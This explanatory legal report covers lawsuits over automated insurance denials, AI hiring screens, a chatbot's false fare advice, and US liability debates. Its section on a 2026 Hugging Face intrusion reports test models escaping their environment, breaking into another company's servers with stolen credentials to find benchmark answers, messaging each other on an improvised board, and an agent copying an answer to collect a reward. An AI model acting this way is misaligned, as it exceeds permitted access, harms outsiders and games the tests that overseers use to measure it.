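The plaintiffs had employer health plans governed by the federal law ERISA. They claimed that Cigna owed them benefits, broke its duty to run the plans according to their terms, and violated California's Unfair Competition Law. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California let the last two claims continue for some plaintiffs.

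The benefits claim failed because the plaintiffs had not identified plan terms that entitled them to payment for their treatments. The duty claim survived because it concerned who made the decision. According to the complaint, the plans promised that a medical director would decide medical necessity. Cigna argued that its doctors fulfilled this promise by using PxDx. Judge Dale Drozd held that the promise could not reasonably mean letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

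The state claim relied on an older California statute that allows only a licensed physician or another competent licensed professional to deny care for reasons of medical necessity. Judge Drozd reasoned that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request could not even oversee the algorithm. ERISA overrides many state laws but lets states regulate insurance, so this claim could continue too. At this stage, a judge generally must assume the complaint's allegations are true, so the ruling doesn't establish that Cigna's doctors behaved this way.

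The judge dismissed the PxDx claims of three of the six plaintiffs based on Cigna's records. A Cigna medical officer stated that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter, and that Cigna had no such letters for those three. The plaintiffs suspected that Cigna often hid its use of PxDx but had no evidence of it. People who challenge an automated decision may depend on the company's own records to show that software was involved.

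By August 2026 only two named plaintiffs remained, Samantha Dababneh and Randall Rentsch. Rentsch had brought the state claim too late, so Dababneh is now the only named plaintiff pursuing it. Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages under an agreed search procedure, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The parties proposed a March 2027 deadline for arguments over whether the case can represent a whole class of patients. The trial was set for November 2027. A similar lawsuit over PxDx, *Snyder v. Cigna*, is under way in Connecticut.

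### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

*Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, filed in 2023, concerns Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide Medicare benefits, mostly to older people. Patients who leave hospital may need further care in a nursing facility. The plaintiffs say that nH Predict, a model developed by UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth, set the length of that care. The table draws mainly on the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026).

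| Step | Plaintiffs' account | UnitedHealth's account | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A patient enters a nursing facility | nH Predict estimates how long the patient will need care | It has used the model since July 2019 | Use admitted |
| 2. Staff handle the case | They are expected to follow the prediction | The model does not decide coverage | Disputed |
| 3. UnitedHealth decides to end coverage | The model replaces the doctor's judgment | The plaintiffs' claim rests on a "faulty premise" | Disputed; no finding yet |
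| 4. The patient gets a notice that coverage will end | The notice carries out the model's decision | Medical directors and care coordinators are involved in the decision | Their involvement is UnitedHealth's own account |

The order also cites a 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The timing suggests the model may have contributed, but naviHealth also brought its own staff and procedures, so the increase alone can't show that the model caused it.

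In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed several state-law claims because federal law overrides them. Claims for breach of contract and of the implied duty of good faith survived. They rest on coverage documents in which UnitedHealth said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions.

UnitedHealth then asked the court to limit the first stage of evidence-gathering to whether the model had replaced doctors in the named plaintiffs' cases. The court refused in September 2025, finding that the limit would cause delay and duplicate work, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*.

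The surviving contract and ERISA claims both rest on a promise that people with medical expertise would make the decisions. An online shop could create a similar problem by telling customers that "our staff assess every refund request" while employees approve the model's proposals in bulk. A customer could then argue that the shop broke its promise, even if it was right to refuse the refund.

### The records UnitedHealth had to disclose

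In March 2026 the Minnesota court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over a wide range of internal records, but refused some of the plaintiffs' requests.

| Subject | Ordered | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Handling of claims | Policies and training for nursing-facility claims since January 2017 | Policies for two other types of facility where UnitedHealth does not use the model |
| The model | How it works, its goals, whether its makers meant it to replace doctors' decisions, and who built it | Source code, data, rules and the medical guidelines behind it |
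| Money | Projected savings on care after hospital stays | Overall revenue and profits |
| Staff | Evaluations, pay and discipline of care coordinators and medical directors who recommend such care | Disciplinary records of all naviHealth employees |
| Oversight | The internal AI Review Board's records on nH Predict, its members' names, and government investigations | Internal investigations of other AI tools |

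The court didn't think the source code was relevant to the contract claims. That makes sense, because UnitedHealth had promised that certain people would decide, and the code cannot show how much freedom those people had. The personnel records may be more revealing. If managers penalised a coordinator for recommending care beyond the predicted date, that would suggest the prediction effectively determined the decision. If staff often departed from the predictions without penalty, UnitedHealth's account would look much stronger. A close match between predictions and decisions could result from either pressure on staff or an accurate model.

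In May the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) moved the deadlines for evidence and class certification. UnitedHealth later asked to add a filed-rate defence, which can block claims that would in effect change a price a regulator has approved. In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), filed in August, the plaintiffs objected that the deadline for adding defences had passed more than a year earlier.

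### Do the new laws require a decision or a signature?

California's SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, took effect in January 2025. It bars AI, algorithms and other software tools from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or other competent professional must make that decision after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history, where applicable, and individual circumstances. The tool may not rely only on data about groups of patients, and regulators can inspect it.

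The law therefore requires a qualified person to make the decision, not just sign off on it. Because the law covers software tools in general, an insurer gains little by arguing that its system is not AI. It also covers reviews after treatment, which is when Cigna uses PxDx. A doctor who saw only a list of mismatched codes would struggle to show that they had considered a patient's individual circumstances. Judge Drozd had read the older California statute similarly, but SB 1120 makes the requirement explicit and specifies what the reviewer must consider.

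Other states take different approaches. Arizona's HB 2175, in force since mid-2026, requires a medical director to individually review each denial based on medical necessity, using independent medical judgment and not relying solely on anyone else's recommendation. Texas's SB 815, in force since September 2025, instead restricts the software. It bars automated systems from making an adverse decision "wholly or partly" but allows them to help with administrative work. It could be hard to settle whether a system that flags claims for refusal is partly making the decision.

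State laws don't cover every insurer's decisions. Federal law displaces most state regulation of Medicare Advantage, so SB 1120 would probably not have helped the UnitedHealth plaintiffs. State insurance laws also generally don't apply to health plans that employers fund themselves. Under federal guidance from February 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers may use software to help predict how long a patient will need care, but they may not end coverage based on the prediction alone.

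None of the three state laws sets a minimum review time, and reviewers could easily meet a fixed minimum by leaving a case open on the screen. Regulators could learn more from a log of which records the reviewer opened, how long the review took and whether the reviewer changed the proposed result. They could also have independent doctors check a sample of the decisions. The refund shop could do the same on a smaller scale. It could record whether an employee opened the order and the photograph before refusing a claim, and have a second employee reassess some refusals without seeing the model's proposal.

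## Mobley v. Workday: when a software vendor counts as the employer's agent

Cigna and UnitedHealth face lawsuits over tools that they or their subsidiaries built. In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants are suing a company that sells screening software to other businesses. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). A federal court in California has let the case proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. Under this theory, the agent is Workday itself, so it doesn't matter that software can't be a legal agent.

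### A hundred rejections

Derek Mobley, an African American man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday in February 2023. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), he alleged that he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform since 2017 and got none of them. He also alleged that one of these jobs, at Hewlett Packard, matched the contract work he was already doing there, and that he applied for another at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at 1:50 a.m.

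Mobley says Workday trained its tools on biased data. He says the tools could infer his race and age from his 1995 degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college. Some employers also required personality tests, and he says people with depression do worse on them.

The court dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024 because he had not said whether the tools applied the employers' criteria, Workday's own algorithms or both (Law and the Workplace, 2024). He then refiled with more detail.

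In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin found the new complaint sufficient for a claim of disparate impact, which means that a practice puts a protected group at a significant disadvantage, whether or not anyone intended it. Like the judge in the Cigna case, she had to assume that the allegations were true. How much 100 rejections would prove at trial depends on how often comparable applicants succeed. If each application has an independent chance p of passing the first screen, the chance of 100 failures in a row is:

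(1 − p)¹⁰⁰

With a 5% pass rate, that would happen to about 0.6% of applicants, but with a 1% pass rate it would happen to about 37%. Only data on other applicants can show which pass rate is closer to the real one. The rejection at 1:50 a.m. suggests that nobody read the application, but it doesn't show that a model rejected it, because a fixed rule written by the employer would have worked just as fast.

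### Finding workers and rejecting them

Three federal statutes on race, age and disability discrimination bind both employers and employment agencies. Judge Lin rejected the theory that Workday is an employment agency because the statutes define an agency as a business that procures workers, meaning it finds them. Mobley had found the vacancies himself, and Workday's software screened him only after he applied.

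But the statutes also define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Federal appeals courts in other regions had held that a company becomes such an agent when an employer delegates a traditional function to it, such as hiring or firing. Mobley alleged that Workday's customers had delegated the task of rejecting candidates to Workday. Workday replied that the word "agent" only makes employers liable for their agents, not the agents themselves liable. Judge Lin ruled that Workday had raised this argument too late and that the wording of the statutes also contradicted it.

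She tested Workday's position with a hypothetical vendor whose tool secretly screens out graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers don't know, so they haven't discriminated intentionally. If the law doesn't cover the vendor either, nobody is liable for intentional discrimination, though the employers could still face disparate-impact claims. Mobley's own claims of intentional discrimination failed because he had alleged at most that Workday knew about the effects of its tools, which isn't enough to show intent. He can ask to restore those claims if he finds evidence of intent.

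### Whose criteria does the software apply?

Judge Lin accepted that many software vendors are not agents. If an employer sorts applicants by birthdate in a spreadsheet and removes everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker has no part in the decision, and neither does the email provider that delivers the rejections. Workday's software, by contrast, was allegedly "participating in the decision-making process" by recommending some candidates and rejecting others, rather than applying employers' criteria "in a rote way".

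This distinction resembles the one between a rules engine and a model call, but the two don't fully match. In *Spirt*, one of the precedents Judge Lin relied on, a benefits administrator used mortality tables that led to higher payments for men. The tables were as fixed as any rules engine, but the administrator was still liable because the employer had delegated employee benefits to it. Agent status depends on whether the employer handed over the function, and who chose the criteria is a good sign of that.

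| Software | Employer chose the criteria | Vendor chose the criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Spreadsheet filter: vendor is not an agent | Mortality tables in *Spirt*: administrator was an agent |
| Model | Model checks each CV for a licence the employer requires: unsettled | Mobley's account of Workday: vendor is an agent, if he proves it |

The unsettled case is likely to become common, because many businesses now write their policy in a prompt and let a model apply it. A model that only checks whether applicants have a licence adds little to the employer's standard. But if the prompt asks for "strong communicators", the model has to supply most of the standard, and it becomes harder to say that the employer made the choice.

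### The age claim becomes a collective action

In May 2025 Judge Lin let Mobley notify other people aged 40 and over who had applied for jobs through Workday since 24 September 2020. The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) covers only the age claim, and each person has to opt in. At this stage plaintiffs need little more than a plausible case that their situations are similar.

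An applicant can belong to the collective only if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application, the result was something other than a recommendation to hire, and Workday either passed the result to the employer or rejected the application automatically. One of the tools, Candidate Skills Match, compares an application with the job posting and reports a match such as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". An applicant with a "low" score could qualify, but one screened only on criteria that the employer selected could not, even if the screening ran on Workday's platform.

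Workday argued that nobody could belong to the collective, because its AI makes no recommendations and cannot reject an applicant without some employer involvement. Judge Lin answered that a tool can participate in a decision without making it alone. Unqualified applicants may join because the alleged injury is having to compete on unequal terms, though they may not be able to claim damages.

Workday said employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period, and that the notice might reach hundreds of millions of people. Judge Lin replied that widespread discrimination, if it occurred, was no reason to leave the applicants uninformed. More than 15,000 people have joined the case.

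### Rulings since May 2025

The table draws on the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's and Law360's histories of *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* and on HR Dive's report of the March 2026 ruling. None of these rulings decides whether Workday's software disadvantages anyone.

| Date | Ruling | Question decided |
|---|---|---|
| Late July 2025 | Applicants screened by HiredScore, a product Workday acquired in 2024, stay in the collective for now | Who may join |
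| 2 December 2025 | Court approves a plan for notifying applicants | Procedure |
| 6 March 2026 | Job applicants may bring disparate-impact claims under the age statute; some California claims and one disability claim fail, with leave to amend | Meaning of the statute; adequacy of the complaint |
| 29 May 2026 | Workday may withhold its bias-testing data | Evidence |
| 22 June 2026 | Amended California and disability claims proceed; a new race claim and a new theory about Workday's own hiring do not | Adequacy of the complaint |
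| Early July 2026 | Workday may not appeal immediately on the age statute | Timing of an appeal |

In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, Bussing sums up the March order as "not much, carry on". That understates its importance, because the opposite ruling on the age statute would have removed the basis for the entire collective action. A later appeal could still overturn the ruling, since Workday had cited decisions from appeals courts in two other federal circuits to support its reading of the statute.

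The June ruling strengthens the case against vendors under California law. Workday had argued that it could be liable as an agent only if its customers were liable. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Judge Lin rejected this argument, following a California Supreme Court decision that makes an agent directly liable for its own regulated activities. The plaintiffs therefore don't have to prove that any particular employer broke the law. In 2024, by contrast, Mobley's claim that Workday had aided and abetted discrimination failed partly because he had not identified an employer that discriminated. The California claims can also cover applicants in other states, because the plaintiffs allege that Workday developed and ran the tools from its California headquarters.

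The ruling on bias tests could make the plaintiffs' case harder to prove. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that a magistrate judge held that attorney-client privilege protects the bias-testing data because Workday's lawyers had curated it. Under this ruling, a vendor can test its product for bias and keep the results from the people who say it harmed them. Privilege may encourage companies to test candidly, but outsiders then have to build their own statistics from the applicants' records.

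### The fight over group claims

On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up the age collective and to refuse class status for the claims of race, sex, age and disability discrimination. According to Bot Mutiny, Workday argues that, for most of the people who joined, there is no evidence that its AI ever scored them. Workday also says the plaintiffs' expert declined to give an opinion on causation and did not analyse age, because the data contained no ages. Judge Lin had suggested in 2025 that graduation years could stand in for ages. If Workday is right about the expert, the plaintiffs have a serious problem, since they must prove both a disparity and its cause.

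Workday also argues, less convincingly, that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. Suppose the feature cut older applicants' chance of an interview from 10% to 6%. Someone who sent 20 applications to employers with the feature on and 20 to employers with it off would expect about one interview from the former and two from the latter. Few people would notice the difference, but across a million applications it would mean 40,000 fewer interviews. A proper test would compare older and younger applicants with similar qualifications at the employers that used the feature.

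The hearing on both requests is set for 9 March 2027. Even if Workday wins at the hearing, individual plaintiffs could continue with their own claims. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* notes that an April 2025 executive order told federal agencies to stop using disparate impact in enforcement. Private lawsuits like this one therefore matter more now.

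### Air Canada and its chatbot

Judge Lin's reasoning depends on statutes that expressly cover an employer's agents. It doesn't apply automatically to a vendor whose software causes a wrong payment or deletes a database, and it doesn't bind other courts even in discrimination cases. A claimant whose case falls outside those statutes must rely on another law, or on contract, negligence or product liability. Some proposed laws would create further claims against developers.

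A claim against the deployer is usually simpler. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) came before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the airline's chatbot said that Moffatt could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The airline did not allow applications after travel, and the chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct policy.

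Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it. The tribunal also found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that a customer had no reason to check one part of the website against another. It didn't need to know how the chatbot worked or who had built it to reach these findings. It awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees. The decision does not bind courts, but it follows ordinary principles of negligent misrepresentation.

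### Who would answer for a refund?

Suppose the shop's model tells the customer with the cracked coffee machine that claims are open for 90 days, when the policy allows 30. The customer waits 60 days, and the rules engine correctly refuses the claim. On the reasoning in *Moffatt*, the shop would owe compensation because the customer reasonably relied on its statement and lost 140 euros. Linking to the correct policy would probably not protect the shop. If the customer had missed the 30-day deadline before asking, the false answer would have caused no loss, and the claim for compensation would fail.

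The vendor of the model step would be harder to hold liable. Laws on hiring don't cover refunds, so a customer would need a comparable law that applied to a seller's agents. Under a hypothetical law that barred sellers and their agents from refusing refunds in ways that disadvantage older people, a vendor that only ran the shop's 200-euro rule would resemble the spreadsheet maker. But if the vendor sold a fraud score based on its own data and criteria, and the workflow automatically refused customers with poor scores, it would look much more like Workday as Mobley describes it. The shop would remain liable too, because delegating a function doesn't release a business from liability.

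A general-purpose model that reads a refund policy written by the shop falls between those two cases. Its developer has a good argument that nobody delegated refunds to it. The company that turned the model into a refund product has a weaker argument, particularly if it advertised that the product decides claims. Judge Lin counted similar advertising against Workday, citing its website's statement that the software could move candidates forward or "automatically" disposition them.

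A customer could show the vendor's role in a refusal only if the log separated the shop's rules from the vendor's score. For each refusal, the shop should therefore record the score, the threshold, who set the threshold, and whether an employee could have overridden the result.

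## The Hugging Face intrusion and the US dispute over who is liable

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Workday says that its customers, not its software, made the hiring decisions, but no customer was involved in the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI had built the models, was running them itself and controlled the environment they escaped from. American lawyers disagree about which laws cover an intrusion that nobody ordered, and several proposals in Congress would change who pays for future ones.

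### How a test reached another company

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, gave the first public account of the intrusion, which it said an autonomous agent system had carried out over a weekend. Hugging Face did not yet know whose model the system used. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the models were its own.

OpenAI had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. To measure the models' full ability, it had made them less likely to refuse such work and had left off the filters that protect its public products. The test environment was not supposed to give the models direct access to the internet. They escaped it, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and got in with stolen credentials and previously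 unknown software flaws. OpenAI explained that they were "hyperfocused" on a narrow goal. The most important legal distinction, made by the San Francisco broadcaster KQED, is that the models had instructions to hack but not to break into another company's servers.

OpenAI published a technical report in August. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had tampered with its public models and datasets. Its main costs were therefore probably investigation and repair, which included rebuilding machines and replacing credentials.

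The report also lists warnings that OpenAI missed. About a month before a monitoring alert on 27 June, an internal team had seen agents reach the internet without permission and leave messages for one another on an improvised board. The alert led staff back to that board, but they decided the test could continue. Training may have made the behaviour more likely, because some models had earned rewards after exploiting flaws in their environment. In one case, an agent copied the answer from a program it was supposed to recreate and was rewarded as if it had done the work.

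Accounts conflict on who noticed the intrusion. OpenAI wrote in July that its security team had discovered the activity internally. According to California's lawsuit, OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. Both could be partly true if OpenAI's staff saw odd activity without realising where it led. Hugging Face had already stopped the intrusion by the time the two companies spoke.

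### California's lawsuit

State attorneys general began questioning OpenAI in August. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena, and the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a joint demand from 15 states. The Pennsylvania statement says OpenAI had "released" an experimental model, but OpenAI says the prototype that drove most of the intrusion was for internal research only. That could put it outside laws on products that a company sells.

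California sued on 16 November 2026. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two state laws, neither of which requires proof that anyone meant to break into Hugging Face.

California is suing OpenAI partly under the Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices. The state says OpenAI misled the public by saying it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports that the complaint also accuses OpenAI of not building the continuous monitoring that its own safety policy called for. The claims that survived against Cigna and UnitedHealth similarly seek to hold each company to its description of its own process.

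The other is public nuisance, which traditionally dealt with blocked roads and foul smells. California argues that unsafe testing endangers everyone who depends on a computer connected to the internet. The theory has some support in California precedent. In 2017, an appeals court there upheld a nuisance verdict against companies that had promoted lead paint while knowing it was dangerous. A nuisance claim asking for abatement requires a danger that still exists, so California stresses in its complaint that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also describes later discoveries of similar attacks, including some on foreign government databases that hold health information.

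California wants a court order that changes how OpenAI tests its models, and it wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices it challenges. It also seeks civil penalties of 2,500 dollars per violation, according to EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026). The total depends heavily on what counts as a violation:

80 losses of control × 2,500 = 200,000 dollars

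17,600 actions against Hugging Face × 2,500 = 44 million dollars

Either sum would matter less to OpenAI than an order restricting its research. The penalties would not go to Hugging Face, which would have to bring its own claim to recover its costs. Hugging Face's chief executive has publicly thanked OpenAI for its collaboration, so a state may be the only party with much interest in suing.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). Pusateri also said that OpenAI had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the attorney general. The complaint disputes the cooperation, alleging that OpenAI answered subpoenas mostly with public material and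 redacted messages.

The point about other laboratories has some basis, since Anthropic and Meta have both said their models hacked real systems during testing. But a common practice can still be careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held a tugboat owner liable for sailing without working radios, even though few owners supplied them. The other laboratories' disclosures also make it harder for any of them to call the next escape unforeseeable. No court has yet tested California's allegations.

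### Whose permission does an agent need?

The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, defines criminal offences and usually lets a victim with at least $5,000 in losses sue. Its most widely used provision applies to someone who intentionally accesses a computer "without authorization" or goes beyond the access they have. AI agents complicate the questions of whether access was authorised and whether it was intentional.

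*Amazon v. Perplexity* is about authorisation. Perplexity makes Comet, a browser with an AI agent that can search and buy on Amazon for users who log in to their own accounts. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the agent off its site, then sued in November 2025, alleging that Perplexity had disguised the agent as an ordinary browser.

Perplexity argues that its agent does only what the user could do by hand. It says people may ask an assistant to shop for them, and that a store that could ban the assistant could also force customers to look at its advertisements and recommendations. Amazon replies that it owns the computers the agent uses, even if the account may be the user's. It also argues that an agent can make mistakes with a customer's money, and that a site can't manage that risk unless it can tell agents from people.

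In March 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco found that Amazon was likely to win because Perplexity's Comet had its users' permission but not Amazon's. The judge ordered Perplexity to keep Comet out of the password-protected parts of Amazon's site, but an appeals court put the order on hold the same month. The judge's reasoning matches *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which the same appeals court held that Facebook users could not authorise a company to enter their accounts after Facebook had barred it. The court compared the company to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and arrives with a shotgun at the bank, which can refuse entry despite the friend's consent.

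If that reasoning stands, a valid login does not always make an agent's access legal. Suppose the refund shop's agent checks deliveries by logging in to a courier's website with the shop's account. Once the courier tells the shop that it doesn't allow agents, further visits by the agent could break federal law, although an employee could still use the same password.

### Whose intent counts?

The Hugging Face intrusion raises a problem of intent that the Perplexity case did not, because Perplexity knew that Comet was visiting Amazon. The models clearly had no permission to enter Hugging Face, but it is hard to find a person who intended them to. Software can't commit a crime, and a company's intent normally comes from its staff. OpenAI's staff intended the models to attack targets inside the test.

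A prosecutor could argue that OpenAI launched programs meant to break into computers after its staff had seen some of them reach the internet. That is good evidence of recklessness, but this part of the CFAA requires intentional access. Sometimes the law treats a person as intending a result that they know is practically certain, and repeated testing can make some escape very likely. If each test run has a 1% chance of an escape, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one escape in 300 runs is:

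1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

Courts are generally unwilling to infer intent from odds like these when nobody knows who the victim will be. A large carmaker is practically certain that some of its cars will kill people, but it doesn't intend those deaths. A court might decide differently if a laboratory knew its agents were already heading for a particular company and let them continue.

A victim can't avoid the problem by suing under the CFAA for carelessness, because the statute expressly rules out civil claims for the "negligent design or manufacture" of software. California's own computer crime law also requires a person to act knowingly. This gap affects only the hacking statutes and doesn't prevent claims for ordinary negligence, nuisance or misleading promises.

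### What California's ban on blaming the AI leaves open

In a negligence claim in California, OpenAI could not defend itself by arguing that its models had acted on their own. AB 316, California's law on autonomous AI, rules out that defence for everyone in the supply chain, including a small business that only bought the product.

AB 316 does not create a new claim or make anyone strictly liable. The claimant still has to prove negligence. The defendant keeps the defences of causation and foreseeability, and may argue that somebody else was partly at fault. In a case about the PocketOS deletion, for example, the company that made the agent could argue that PocketOS was partly at fault for leaving the token in a file.

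A developer that cannot use "the model acted autonomously" as a defence could still use much of the same evidence to argue that no reasonable developer could have predicted what the model did. OpenAI might say that it could not foresee an escape through an unknown flaw in another company's software. The warnings in May and June would weaken that argument, because if a developer already knows that agents are getting out, another escape can be foreseeable even when its exact route is not.

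AB 316 also refers to harm "to the plaintiff", so it is less clear how it applies when the state sues on behalf of the public. It defines AI by whether a system infers its outputs from its inputs, which probably excludes a plain rules engine, though a defence that a rules engine acted autonomously was unlikely to succeed anyway.

### The case for existing law, and Weil's objection

Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the Trump administration opposes new rules and expects lawsuits to keep AI companies careful. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, also prefers existing liability law. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection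 agency, takes the related view that agents are tools and that the people who make and use them are already responsible for them.

Several good arguments support this position. Courts have applied negligence law to cars, computers and medical devices without needing a new statute for each. Treating an agent as a tool also keeps attention on people who can change something, such as whoever issued the token or ignored the alert. If the law treated the agent as a separate actor, companies might use it to avoid liability, as Air Canada tried to do with its chatbot. A statute written for the agents of 2026 could also be out of date before a court interpreted it.

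Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, told Bloomberg that agents could do things that would be crimes if a person did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". For example, without warning signs like those in the Hugging Face case, a laboratory could isolate its models as well as anyone knows how, watch them closely, and still have one escape and damage a stranger's systems. The CFAA would not apply because nobody intended the access, and a negligence claim would fail because nobody was careless. The stranger would pay for the damage, although the laboratory chose to run the test and hoped to profit from it.

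In academic work since 2024, Weil has argued for strict liability for such harms, and for extra damages when an accident narrowly avoids becoming a catastrophe. The extra damages are meant to strengthen deterrence, because no company could pay for a real catastrophe and the threat of a lawsuit after one is therefore not enough.

Ferguson's description of agents as tools doesn't answer Weil, because current law often doesn't hold the owner of a dangerous tool liable if the owner took care. Bessent's sentence, read literally, goes further than current law by making creators liable even if they weren't careless. The dispute is about accidents that happen despite reasonable care. The Hugging Face intrusion is a weak example of such an accident, because OpenAI's own report contains evidence of carelessness.

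### Carelessness or strict liability

Learned Hand, the judge who wrote the tugboat opinion, later proposed a test for carelessness that American lawyers still use. A precaution is one that a reasonable person would take if its cost, B, is less than the loss it prevents, which is the reduction in probability, Δp, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

B < Δp × L

To use invented figures, suppose an escape would cost outsiders $50 million and a laboratory's current set-up gives a 10% chance of one each year.

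| Precaution | Yearly cost | Chance of escape | Expected loss prevented | Careless to omit it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better isolation | $2 million | Falls from 10% to 2% | 0.08 × 50 = $4 million | Yes |
| Constant human monitoring as well | $3 million | Falls from 2% to 1% | 0.01 × 50 = $0.5 million | No |

Under either negligence or strict liability, the laboratory pays for the isolation but skips the monitoring, which would cost 3 million dollars to save half a million. The remaining 2% risk has an expected cost of 1 million dollars a year, which outsiders bear under negligence and the laboratory bears under strict liability. Strict liability also gives the laboratory a reason to consider whether a test is worth running at all, while in a negligence case the court normally examines only how carefully the laboratory ran it.

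The rules also require different evidence. To apply Hand's test, a court needs to know what each precaution would have cost and how much it would have helped, and the laboratory holds most of that information. This is the main argument of the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group concerned with large-scale AI risks that has drafted a model bill. It calls proof of negligence "an impossible burden" when a few developers hold all the evidence. It adds that developers use contracts to shift liability to smaller businesses, which have little ability to test or repair the model.

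Outsiders can obtain evidence about a company's AI systems, but it is difficult. The court in Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over internal records about its model, and OpenAI itself published the warnings it had missed. But UnitedHealth's opponents needed more than two years of litigation to obtain that order, and Workday persuaded a judge that its bias tests were privileged. Even California's attorney general, who has subpoena powers that private claimants lack, says that OpenAI withheld details of most of its incidents. A small company with $100,000 in losses would probably give up long before it obtained such records.

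Opponents answer that developers can't control every deployment. A general-purpose model may run inside thousands of products, with permissions the developer never sees. The company that grants those permissions can often prevent an accident most cheaply, by issuing a narrower token or keeping a separate backup. If the developer always paid, that company would have less reason to take such precautions. Developers would also have to charge careful customers for the accidents of careless ones, and a developer that gives its model away would have no income to cover the risk.

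This objection is strong in a case like PocketOS, where other companies controlled what the agent could do, but it does not apply to the Hugging Face case, where OpenAI controlled everything except its victim. Strict liability therefore best suits harms that happen while a developer is running its own models. The Future of Life Institute's bill does not quite fit these harms, because it covers developers who "develop and release" the most powerful systems, and only if the harm is catastrophic. An unreleased prototype that steals test answers would meet neither condition.

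### Four proposals in Congress

Congress has not passed any of the four main proposals, and they differ in what a claimant would have to prove.

| Proposal | Who pays | On what proof | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Developer; deployer in limited cases | A careless design, poor warning, broken promise or dangerous defect | Introduced in the Senate in September 2025 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act (Hawley and Murphy) | Developer | No reasonable limits on the model's hacking skills | Announced by early October 2026 |
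| CLAIM Act (Trahan) | Developer | Harm, even if the developer took reasonable care | Draft, October 2026 |
| AI AGENT Act (Warner) | Presumably the agent's provider | Disloyalty to the user or misuse of the user's data | Draft summary, June 2026 |

The AI LEAD Act is the oldest and most detailed proposal. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley wrote it mainly with chatbots and children in mind. According to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Hawley's office, the bill would classify AI systems as products, which would settle a question that American courts now decide case by case. PolicyRisk, a site that tracks legislation, lists Peter Welch and Angus King among its cosponsors.

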